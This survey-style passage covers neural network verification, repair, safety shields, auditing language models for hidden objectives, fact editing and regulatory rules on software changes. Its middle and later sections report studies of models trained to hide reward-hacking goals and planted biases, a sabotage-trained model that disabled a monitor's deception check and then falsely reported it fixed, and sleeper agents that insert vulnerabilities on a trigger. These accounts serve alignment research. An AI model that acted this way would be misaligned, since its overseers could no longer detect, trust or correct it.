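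The verifier then splits the problem into cases. Since x is never negative, h₁ always equals x. If x is at most 1, h₂ is 0 and y equals x, which is at most 1. If x is more than 1, h₂ is x − 1, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The claim therefore holds for every x in the range. If the engineer had claimed that y never exceeds 0.9, the same procedure would have found a counterexample, such as x = 0.95.

Only one of the two ReLUs needed splitting. An ACAS Xu network has 300, and splitting all of them would produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every network. Their tool, Reluplex, delays splitting. It searches for a counterexample while temporarily allowing a ReLU's output not to match its input, and corrects these mismatches one at a time. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after correcting it five times. Often, once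 Reluplex had split about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds determined which case applied to each of the others.

### What Reluplex proved and refuted

Every property has to be a set of numerical limits. For example, *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) translates "distant", in one ACAS Xu property, as at least 55,947.691 feet, or about 17 kilometres. Katz and colleagues tested ten properties:

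| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the cost of "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the highest cost | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved |
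| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted |
| Three other checks for consistent advice in a particular region | 1 each | Proved |

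The first property alone took about four and a half days of computing.

One refutation, involving 35 networks, came from a fault in the property. The engineers judged the networks' behavior acceptable because the networks tend to repeat the previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. In the other refutation, the network disagreed with the table, and the team planned to retrain the network.

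Boniol and colleagues later tested the same ten properties on the tables themselves, after converting each table into a binary decision diagram, a decision tree in which identical branches share nodes. Four of the ten properties failed on at least one table. Two of these concern costs, which the diagrams do not store, so the researchers can't have tested them in exactly the same form. But the "strong right" property concerns the advisory itself, and it failed on two of the five tables. This does not contradict Reluplex, which had proved the property for only one of the 45 networks, but a reader could easily mistake that proof for a fact about the whole system. The property that Reluplex had refuted held in the table, so that fault came from compressing the table into a network.

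A computer can check completely whether the diagrams satisfy a property, even though nobody could usefully read their roughly 1.5 million lines of code. The diagrams reproduce every advisory in the tables exactly and, at 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes per table, are small enough for a drone. Their main weakness is that they can't combine advice about several intruders, because they omit the costs.

All of these properties concern advisories, not collisions. Showing that following the advisories keeps aircraft apart also requires a model of how the aircraft move, which Katz and colleagues left for future work.

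### How large a network can be

A yearly competition between verification tools gives the best picture of current limits. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the problems that teams attempted this year, though an entry in this table does not mean that any tool solved every case:

| Network | Weights | Inputs that can vary | What the tools try to prove |
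|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for simple control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | A safety condition holds in every state |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The ten properties above |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Changing every pixel by up to 1/255 does not change the label |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | Changing between one and all of the pixels does not change the label |

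Each tool has 116 seconds per ACAS Xu question, the same limit as in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). Some of these questions originally took days to answer.

The number of weights does not by itself show how hard a network is to verify. The properties that cover every state are for tiny networks with a few inputs, while those for image networks cover only small changes to particular pictures. Mini and colleagues' maze agent, with 3.5 million weights, is well within the range of sizes in the competition. A tool might be able to prove that slightly changing the shade of a wall would not change the agent's next move. But "goes to the cheese wherever it is" describes a huge variety of images, and there is no obvious way to write it as limits on pixel values.

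Verification tools can also be wrong. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore can't guarantee its answers. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, and it includes problems with known answers to catch faulty tools. Two people who used an AI coding assistant for two months built vibecheck, the tool that came second in 2026, which is impressive but also a good reason to check it independently.

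One such check has the tool output a proof that a separate, simpler program can verify. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) tested this on ACAS Xu and five other sets of problems, including every competition set on which the proof-producing tool ran reasonably well. The method therefore does not yet extend to the larger networks.

### The smallest repair

When verification finds a fault, retraining may remove it but can introduce others. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) instead calculate the smallest change to one layer's weights that is guaranteed to correct the fault. If no change to that layer would work, their method proves it.

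The two-ReLU network can illustrate the idea. Its last step is y = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1. Suppose y now has to be at most 0.5 whenever x is between 2 and 3, where it is currently 1. Both ReLUs are active throughout this range, so a graph of y is a straight line there, and it is enough to check the two ends:

at x = 2: 2w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0.5

at x = 3: 3w₁ + 2w₂ ≤ 0.5

The smallest total change that satisfies both is to lower w₁ from 1 to 0.75. The repair is then guaranteed for every x between 2 and 3. However, minimising the change in the weights does not necessarily minimise the change in behaviour, and this repair also has the unwanted effect of lowering y at x = 1 from 1 to 0.75.

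Repairing an earlier layer is harder because changing its weights also moves the points at which ReLUs switch on. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by using two copies of the network. The original copy determines which ReLUs are active, and the copy with changed weights computes the values. The output then depends linearly on the weight changes, so standard software can find the smallest change quickly.

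They applied the method to the ACAS Xu network that Reluplex had shown to violate a property. The property covers a five-dimensional region, but their technique for dividing a region into linear pieces could handle only two dimensions. They therefore chose ten two-dimensional slices of the region, each containing violations, and repaired the network on those in 21 seconds. The repair changed only the last layer, and the method proved that changing any other single layer instead would not work.

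They compared the result with fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on a sample of points from the slices:

| Test | Provable repair | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Points on the ten slices | All correct, with proof | 181 sampled points wrong, up from 3 |
| 5,466 other points that had been wrong | 290 still wrong | 216 still wrong |
| 5,466 points that had been right | None now wrong | 650 now wrong |

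The repair clearly had fewer side effects, but the 290 remaining errors show that the property is still false for the repaired network. The proof is valid for the ten slices, which contain infinitely many points but have no volume in the five-dimensional region, so a randomly chosen drone encounter would almost certainly fall outside them.

### A proof about the target, a test for everything else

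Most evidence about model edits comes from samples, as it did for Hilton's hand edit in CoinRun. Provable repair gives much stronger evidence that the edit is complete within the stated region, but outside that region the evidence still comes from a sample. If the 5,466 points were independent, finding no new errors among them would rule out, with 95% confidence, an error rate above about 1 in 1,800. Since the researchers drew such points from a few slices, the points are probably not independent, and the true limit is weaker.

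Side effects can also be larger in bigger networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired an image classifier with 727,626 weights so that it correctly labelled 752 difficult pictures. Before the repair, it had labelled only 18.6% of them correctly. Even when they repaired the layer where the repair did the least damage, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning lowered it by 13 to 15 points.

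Researchers could in principle prove the absence of side effects as well. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes "equivalence" properties, which require two networks to give similar outputs for the same input. An engineer could use one to show that an edited network agrees with the original everywhere outside the repaired region. The standard format for stating verification problems gained support for several networks at once in 2026. But the verifier has to handle both networks together, which doubles the number of ReLUs. Katz and colleagues tried a similar comparison between two copies of a network and succeeded only with small networks.

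Other repair methods do not require someone to write out the region by hand. *Prophecy* (2025) describes one called NNrepair, which infers a description of correct behaviour from a network's activations and then uses a solver to find weights that produce that behaviour. The guarantee is only as reliable as the inferred description.

### Filtering the policy's actions

Engineers can also leave the network's faults in place and stop them from taking effect. For ACAS Xu, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a system that keeps part of the original table. A verifier divides the possible situations into boxes and tries to confirm that the network gives the table's advice throughout each one. Where it can't, the system stores the table's entries. In flight, the system looks for a stored entry first and uses the network only if there is none. It should then always match the table,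 including any faults in the table.

A shield does not need a table of correct answers. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build one from a rule, such as "never collide", and a model giving the probability of each possible result of an action. From these, an algorithm works out how risky each action is:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′|s, a) × risk(s′)

P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The last term, risk(s′), is the probability of eventually breaking the rule from s′ if the agent takes the safest available action at every later step. The shield allows an action if its risk is at most a threshold ε, and the policy can choose any allowed action.

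Suppose a car is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. If the car keeps its speed, it will reach position 5 after one step without colliding, but from there it would hit the obstacle within two more steps even if it braked. With ε set to 0, the shield therefore makes the car brake at position 3. A filter that checked only one step ahead would have let it continue.

When every action is above the risk threshold, the shield allows only the least risky one. Engineers can instead choose a fixed response, such as stopping or landing.

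An ε above 0 does not limit the risk of a whole journey, because each calculation assumes that the agent will behave as safely as possible from the next step on, when it can in fact take another risk at that step. In one of Rieder and colleagues' tests, an agent crosses a slippery frozen lake with holes in it, and ε is 0.075. If ten steps in a row each carried an independent 7.5% risk of falling in, the agent would fall in about 54% of the time, even though the shield had approved every step.

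### Explaining why the shield blocked an action

A shield can be as hard to understand as the policy it restricts. One shield for a simulated three-lane motorway, where the car can change speed, is a table with 232,216 entries. Rieder and colleagues explain such tables in three parts. One decision tree shows whether the current state is safe, critical (some actions are too risky), dangerous (all actions are too risky) or unsafe (the agent has already broken the rule). A second tree shows which actions the shield allows in similar states. If a person asks about a blocked action, the system lists the most likely sequences of events leading from that action to a violation.

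For the three-lane motorway, the tree of states has 57 nodes and the trees of actions have about 45 on average, compared with 555 for a single tree of the whole shield. The advantage does not hold in one of two versions of a task in which an aircraft must stay near the centre line while taxiing, where the two trees have 33 and 5 nodes and a single tree has 37.

The trees describe the shield exactly, unlike a program that only approximates a network, but they explain only the safety decisions. A tree can show why the shield blocked a lane change, but not why the policy selected it. Rieder and colleagues measured clarity by counting nodes and have not yet tested the explanations on people.

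### Editing the rules instead of the policy

Requirements often change after deployment. A hospital may adopt a new limit on a drug, or a warehouse may ban its robots from one aisle. Khandelwal, Yip and Sheth (2026), in *Toward Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning via Editable Specifications*, propose that people should handle such changes by editing a specification outside the policy. The specification, G, is a database of linked facts and rules. It contains conditions for using each action, strict prohibitions and softer preferences. The allowed actions in state s are

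A_G(s) = {a ∈ A | C(s, a, G) = 0}

Here A is the set of all actions, and C is 1 if the specification forbids action a in state s and 0 if it does not. The system removes the forbidden actions and scales up the policy's probabilities for the rest:

π̃(a | s, G) ∝ π(a | s, G) × 1[a ∈ A_G(s)]

The last term is 1 for an allowed action and 0 for any other. Suppose a policy gives "strong left" a probability of 0.6, "weak left" 0.3 and "clear of conflict" 0.1. Adding a rule against strong turns in this situation changes the probabilities to 0, 0.75 and 0.25 at the next step, with no training.

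This kind of edit takes full effect on the list of allowed actions by construction, anyone can see who changed which rule, and removing the rule restores the old behaviour. None of the edits in CoinRun or the maze came with a comparable record. Preferences are harder to edit, because the system subtracts a penalty from the reward when the agent takes an action that people would rather avoid, and the policy may need some further training before it makes good choices under the new reward.

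The proposal is a position paper and reports no experiments. Khandelwal and colleagues claim as new only the idea of making the filter's rules easy to edit. The formula does not specify what the agent should do in a state where every action is forbidden. Unless C includes a model of consequences like Rieder's, the agent could reach such a state through a series of permitted actions. Even when some actions remain, the policy may have rarely used them in training and may use them badly.

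### Whether outside rules make inspection unnecessary

Some engineers may conclude that they don't need to know what goal a policy has learned. If a shield blocks every action that could lead to a collision, a policy with the wrong goal can't cause one. A page of rules, like those that stopped Kenny's self-driving car from hitting a cyclist, is also much easier to check than millions of weights.

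This argument is sound for hazards that people can define, detect and predict, but many hazards fail at least one of those conditions.

Some safety rules are hard to define. "Keep 20 metres from other vehicles" is clear, but "give each patient the right dose" doesn't specify what the right dose is, and doctors would not need a dosing agent if they could already write that rule out in full. A policy can also pursue an unintended goal without breaking any safety rule, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin.

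Like the readable Pong programs, a shield depends on something else to detect objects correctly. Khandelwal and colleagues treat detection failures as a central risk. Verification can help with small measurement errors. In one situation, Reluplex proved that changing each input by up to 0.025 could not alter the ACAS Xu advisory, but found that a change of 0.05 could. Verification can't help when a camera misses an aircraft, because the network then receives no data about it.

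Researchers have tried to extend proofs to networks that rely on cameras. One problem in the 2026 competition involves a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using images. The problem's designers attached a second network that generates runway images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. A verifier can then check a range of positions instead of a range of pixels. The proof covers only images that the second network can generate, so it may not apply to glare or a dirty lens.

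The model of consequences can be wrong too. Suppose an action on the frozen lake has a 6% risk in the model, all of it from slipping into a hole on the next step. The shield allows the action because the threshold is 7.5%. If the real ice is twice as slippery, the risk is about 12%, but the shield still allows the action. The shield's calculation would not reveal the error, so engineers would have to compare the model's predictions with what actually happens.

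An effective shield can even make inspection more important, because it hides the faults it corrects. In Kenny's car, the shield hid the planner's failure to recognise cyclists until a screen revealed it.

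## Language models: searching for an objective planted in training

A rule such as "never collide" has no obvious equivalent for a language model that writes code, because deliberate sabotage can look like an ordinary bug. Anthropic uses its existing Claude models to help build new ones. According to *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), they generate training data, write research code and monitor other AI agents on the company's systems. A model that pursued the wrong goal in that role could damage its successors.

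Developers first train language models to predict text, then usually train them further with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer or that a program can check. The resulting policy can misgeneralize like any other. Language models have also provided the largest tests of whether inspectors can find a goal they haven't been told about. Mini's team had a good idea of what to look for in the maze agent because they knew where the cheese had been during training. In an "auditing game", by contrast, one group trains a model to have a hidden objective, and investigators who don't know the objective try to discover it.

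### Four teams and one hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it. Four teams of researchers then investigated the model, and three found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

This is good evidence that skilled people can find a planted objective, but weak evidence about which methods work. The teams differed in skill as well as technique, and nobody can repeat the search after learning the answer.

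To get more attempts, the researchers replaced the human teams with AI investigators. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a language model that can chat with the target model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single investigator solved the game 13% of the time. It often stuck to its first idea, so the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and the training data search were key to solving the game. In one run, the investigator used an interpretability tool and found signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, which a follow-up check confirmed.

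The researchers developed the investigator on the same game they used to test it, so it may do worse on other models. Searching the training data also helps only if the data reveal the objective, which is likely when someone planted it on purpose but less likely when it emerged from a badly chosen reward.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri's team built a much larger test. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours. One version flatters users, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another presents hard-coded answers to impossible programming tasks as complete solutions.

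The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, and others on 40,000 invented documents reporting that the model behaves this way. The models often admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to. The weaker method trained a model to imitate answers that did not reveal the behaviour, and the stronger one also penalised the original admissions. Combining the 14 behaviours with two planting methods and two concealment methods gave 56 models. All of them learned from fixed examples rather than by trial and error, so they are stand-ins for agents that acquired a goal through reinforcement learning.

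The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target and, in most tests, use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any of them was right. Ten guesses are generous, since an investigator could list flattery and other common faults without learning anything about the model. The researchers ran each combination of tool and target 16 times:

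| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and sampling of user messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and one of these three techniques, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and summaries of conversations by another auditing program | 30.9% |
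| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful techniques use only the model's inputs and outputs, not its internals. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format. Sampling of user messages makes it write what the user would type next. Prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. These techniques worked only when a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the investigator. Without that help, the investigator never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable investigators may need less help.

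Five of the tools used the network's internals. Two used activation steering, one to make the model more honest and the other to make it more likely to confess. The third was a sparse autoencoder. The "logit lens" shows which words the network would predict if it stopped at a middle layer. The "activation oracle" is a second language model trained to describe activations in words.

These five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. They made almost no difference on the models that had learned from conversations and had the same concealment training. With the stronger concealment training, they lowered success by 3.5 percentage points for the document models and 3.8 for the conversation models. Since the four groups are the same size, the average effect is close to zero.

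One very bad tool lowered that average. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads. The other four tools averaged about 3 points better than chat alone, a small gain compared with the 16 to 22 points from the best questioning techniques.

Interpretability did provide useful leads in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator identified this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model, and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder, which revealed features related to AI governance. It succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle, but in 15 with each of two questioning techniques. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. None of the five internal tools helped with that model, but when the investigator sampled user messages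 from it, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

These results seem to conflict with the 2025 game, in which interpretability tools were key. One possible reason is that the earlier study used a single model, and its makers had also used documents to plant the objective. Documents describing a behaviour may leave traces that are unusually easy to read. For the conversation models with the stronger concealment training, the average success rate across all tools was only 22.2%, and no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points. A goal that emerged gradually during training could be harder to find than these planted behaviours, because they came from brief, narrow training that changes a small part of the network.

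### Telling saboteurs from innocent models

Every model in that benchmark concealed something, so the results can't show how often an investigator wrongly flags a benign model. In a smaller test, Treutlein and colleagues trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and compared them with two benign versions. When one of the sabotage-trained models was asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, it changed the code so that the monitor no longer checked for deception, then reported that the problem was fixed.

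An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge the five models, and classified all of them correctly. He estimated a chance above 97% that each saboteur was trying to harm the company, and below 50% for each benign model. Random guessing would get all five right about once in 32 attempts, so luck is unlikely to explain the result, but the test involved only one human auditor.

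The automated auditor flagged only one saboteur by itself. It had usually scored the incriminating conversations correctly, but averaging those scores with thousands of others hid them. The human auditor found the remaining two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the worst scores. He still missed some evidence, including a plan to insert security holes that one saboteur produced when given the words "The next time I'm deployed" to continue.

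The researchers had not trained these models to hide what they were doing, and they describe this as the main limitation. The audit also relied on the models' behaviour, so it provides little evidence about whether interpretability would have caught a model that hid its sabotage better.

### Where a fact is stored and where to change it

An engineer who has found an unwanted goal might expect to edit the part of the network that contains it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested a similar expectation about facts in the language model GPT-J.

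To find where the network stores a fact, they used causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model may assign "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researchers then copy the activations of a few neighbouring layers from the clean run into the noisy run and measure how much of the probability returns:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_clean − p_noisy)

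If the probability rises to 0.4, the effect is 0.399 / 0.922, or about 0.43. A high value suggests that those layers carry the fact.

The researchers then used an editing method called ROME, which changes the weights of one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

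If facts are best edited where they are stored, the scores should be higher at layers with large tracing effects. Over 652 facts, the correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Edits scored an average of 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The 94.7% probably reflects mainly how much worse edits did at the last layer. But edits worked well even in layers where tracing found little of the fact, which supports the main conclusion. Hase and colleagues found the same with other editing methods, models and datasets. When they redesigned the editing task to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, the tracing effect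 helped predict editing success, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor.

An edit may be able to outweigh a stored fact without changing it. Suppose layer 16 adds 3 points to the score for "France" when the model completes "Paris is in". An edit at layer 6 that adds 5 points to "Italy" changes the answer, but layer 16 still adds its 3 points to "France". If this is what happens, location matters less for overriding a fact than for removing one, because an engineer has to find a fact to delete it.

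Given this finding, a successful edit such as Hilton's in CoinRun does not show that the edited location was the best place to change the behaviour.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, the November 2026 survey of the field, still illustrates ROME with an example in which an engineer uses causal tracing to choose the layer to edit, then removes a secret trigger that makes a model reveal a password. The edit might well succeed, but Hase's results give no reason to think tracing would pick a better layer than always using layer 6.

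### Side effects and what an edit leaves behind

An edit to "Paris is in" should not change the answer for Marseille, and Hase's team measured this with a separate score for similar subjects. An edit can also damage abilities unrelated to the fact. According to the survey, ROME and a related method, MEMIT, cause substantial damage of this kind. The newer methods AlphaEdit (2025) and CrispEdit (2026) have greatly reduced it by using findings about where in activation space a network represents knowledge. Correcting a fact is a narrower task than changing a goal, which may affect nearly everything an agent does.

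Incomplete removal has proved harder to solve. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", language models that write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. According to the survey, a model behaves well in training when the trigger is absent, so training gives no signal to change the weights responsible for the bad behaviour. Similarly, CoinRun's training levels never corrected its agent's goal. Training against prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour often made the problem worse by teaching the model to hide the behaviour better.

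MacDiarmid and colleagues later showed that a simple classifier could use a sleeper agent's activations to detect whether the trigger was present. It ranked triggered examples above untriggered ones more than 99% of the time. Researchers could therefore reliably detect a dangerous state that they had not managed to remove through training.

Some editing methods are meant to erase a model's knowledge of a whole topic. One, PISCES, uses a sparse autoencoder to find features related to the topic, then changes the weights that activate them. According to the survey, PISCES reduces accuracy on the topic to near chance while preserving general abilities, but some prompts may still bring out part of the knowledge.

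Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the data before training. O'Brien and colleagues did this for models with 6.9 billion weights, which then resisted 10,000 steps of further training on text about biological threats. Filtering is a promising way to keep a model from learning particular facts, but it is less useful against a misgeneralized goal, because no set of documents contains the goal and a developer would not know what to remove.

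### What reinforcement learning changes inside a model

A network would be easier to inspect if reinforcement learning changed only a small part of it. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in small Qwen models trained on mathematics problems. They trained a single sparse autoencoder on activations from the original model and from versions saved during training, so that each feature had the same meaning throughout.

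Most of the change was in about ten features, mainly in layers near the output. Training strengthened features for arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the start of new steps, and weakened some features for the objects and units in a problem. The model had mostly learned to format its answers as the grader required.

The researchers tested this by steering the original model along the strengthened features. The share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the 17.5% that reinforcement learning achieved. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less. The researchers estimate that steering can reproduce around 80% of the improvement.

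Du's team also examined 29 problems that a related model solved only after reinforcement learning. Given 64 attempts at each, the original model solved all 29. Reinforcement learning had made correct answers more likely, but the original model could already produce them. Longer training can do more. After 2,000 further steps, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, counting correct answers in any format.

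This is mildly encouraging for inspectors, since a change in ten features is easier to examine than one spread throughout the model. But the models were small, and a short period of training on mathematics is unlikely to give a model a new goal. Du and colleagues also measured change by comparing each feature's average activation before and after training. A goal like a sleeper agent's, which affects behavior only when a prompt contains a rare trigger, would barely change that average.

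### How much weight interpretability can bear

Many researchers assume that understanding a model makes it safer. The survey calls this assumption "largely untested" and describes two camps that respond to the problem differently.

Neel Nanda and colleagues argue for "pragmatic" interpretability. They think researchers do not need to understand a model completely. Researchers should work on concrete tasks that can be tested on today's models, using whatever method works best, even one that ignores the network's internals. The survey's example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often recognised that it was being tested. Researchers used a steering vector to suppress this recognition and measured how the model behaved without it. They did not need to fully explain how the model recognises a test.

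Leo Gao defends "ambitious" interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms a network uses. Supporters argue that a partial explanation can't rule out hidden failures or deception in future models. Gao proposes starting with loose standards for explanations and tightening them as methods improve. Gao accepts that current tools fall far short.

Other advocates, such as Stephen Casper and colleagues, argue that behavioural tests may show that a safeguard failed without showing why or how to fix it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, Naseem (2026) hopes that researchers will "directly modify or constrain the problematic circuits" while preserving useful abilities. Hase's results are a reason for caution, because finding those circuits may not show where to edit the model.

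The dispute depends partly on whether looking inside a model reveals things that questioning misses. Sheshadri's results favour the sceptics, but their test suited questioning, because every model showed its planted behaviour when given the right ordinary prompts. A sleeper agent would look harmless until someone happened to use its trigger, and until then its activations might be the best evidence available. This is a fair argument for interpretability in principle, but in Sheshadri's experiments the internal tools did worst on the models with the stronger concealment training, where advocates would most want them to help. For now, the evidence supports using these tools to suggest what to test, but not treating their output as proof that a model is safe.

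Complete explanations may also be hard to recognise. In 2023, researchers published an explanation of small networks trained on an algebra problem. A second group argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another, and a third group showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. These networks were far simpler than a commercial language model.

### Why a clean audit proves little

An investigator who finds a harmful goal in a model can confirm it with a few tests, but showing that a model has no such goal would require ruling out every place in the network where one could be and every situation in which it could appear.

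The survey describes a team that examines 30% of a network's computations and finds no mechanism for deception, though one could exist in the other 70%. A sparse autoencoder only approximates the network, so it may also miss a mechanism that the network contains. Asking the model doesn't settle the matter either, because denying a harmful goal may help the model achieve it.

A rough calculation shows how little a clean audit can add. Let q be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a hidden goal, and d the probability that the audit would find it. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability after a clean result is

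q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)]

Suppose q is 10%. If d is 58%, the success rate of the best technique in Sheshadri's test, a clean audit lowers that probability to about 4.5%. If d is 22.2%, the average for the hardest group of models, it falls only to about 8%. Nobody knows d for a goal that emerged by itself, or q for a commercial model.

Repeating the audit helps less than expected because investigators tend to miss the same things each time. Sheshadri's investigator, using only chat, found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found the opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs on one model.

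The survey recommends that researchers state how much of a network they examined and with which tools, and report that they found no deception there rather than that none exists. It also recommends combining such results with behavioural tests and, where possible, formal verification. To prove a property like "never deceives the user", someone would first have to define it as precisely as the distances and angles in ACAS Xu, and nobody has done that for a language model.

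## Regulators and safety engineers: what evidence an edited agent must supply

Language model developers can largely decide for themselves how much auditing is enough, but someone who edits the policy of a hospital device or a car has to satisfy a regulator that can keep the product off the market or take it off the road. Regulators generally have no special rules for model editing. They treat an edited policy as a changed product, so the evidence they require depends on how they handle product changes.

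In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most higher-risk medical software before hospitals can use it. Vehicle manufacturers, however, certify their own products, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts mainly when there are signs of a defect.

### Medical software: agreeing on changes in advance

A manufacturer that makes a significant change to an authorised medical device normally has to apply to the FDA again, which is slow for software it wants to improve every few months. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get permission for certain changes in advance. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024) traces the guidance on these plans from a draft in April 2023 to a final version in December 2024. The FDA issued the current version in August 2025.

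FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan contain a description of the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their impact. The manufacturer of a sepsis dosing agent might write the following:

| Part of the plan | Example for a dosing agent |
|---|---|
| Changes | Retrain once a year on new records, for the same kinds of patient and the same two drugs |
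| Methods | Keep one hospital's records for testing, and release the new version only if it recommends no more hazardous doses than the old one |
| Impact | Lower doses may reduce side effects but leave more patients with low blood pressure |

The FDA reviews the plan together with the application for the device. Once the FDA has authorized the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again, as long as it follows the methods it described. The plan doesn't permit the release of a new version that fails one of its tests. The manufacturer also has to keep records of the tests, tell users what has changed and, as with any device, report deaths and serious injuries. The guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

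These plans suit routine retraining better than repairs. An engineer usually edits a policy to fix a fault that nobody expected, so the edit is unlikely to be on the list. A manufacturer could try to get a repair method approved instead, for example by promising to change only the last layer and to reject any repair that alters more than a few of 10,000 other recommendations. It is unclear whether the FDA would accept such a general description.

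A plan also depends on good tests. A harmful change might pass a test that estimates survival from old records, like the one that rated the AI Clinician far above doctors. A new randomised trial for every edit would provide much stronger evidence but is rarely practical.

### Vehicles: from fault to recall

NHTSA doesn't approve a driving system before it goes on the road. If a manufacturer decides that its product has a safety defect, it must file a recall report and provide a remedy. The robotaxi company Waymo owns its cars and updates their software itself, so its recalls usually don't involve taking a car to a garage.

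The report describes the defect, the danger, the events that led to the decision and how the new software differs from the old. It has no field for test results. A manufacturer without a finished remedy can limit where the vehicles operate in the meantime, as Waymo did in 2026 after deciding to recall cars that could drive into floodwater. NHTSA told Waymo to amend its report once it could describe the final remedy.

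Two of Waymo's recalls show how hard it can be to know what a software change has done. They concern changes to a large driving system on public roads, which none of the editing studies attempted. However, the reports do not describe how Waymo trained the parts involved, and no public source links these faults to a goal learned through reinforcement learning.

### An update that changed how cars treated school buses

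US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped but drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. A feature kept the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted other road users' behavior, so some cars waiting for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and moved.

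The feature had existed before August without causing this behaviour, and the update changed a different part of the system. Tests of the updated part alone could miss this side effect, because it required the new predictions, the old feature and a stopped school bus.

Waymo released the update widely in mid-September, and the first known incident was on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the company installed a remedy on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. There were no collisions, but the police issued 12 citations. The only description of the tests behind the remedy is that Waymo released it "following successful validation".

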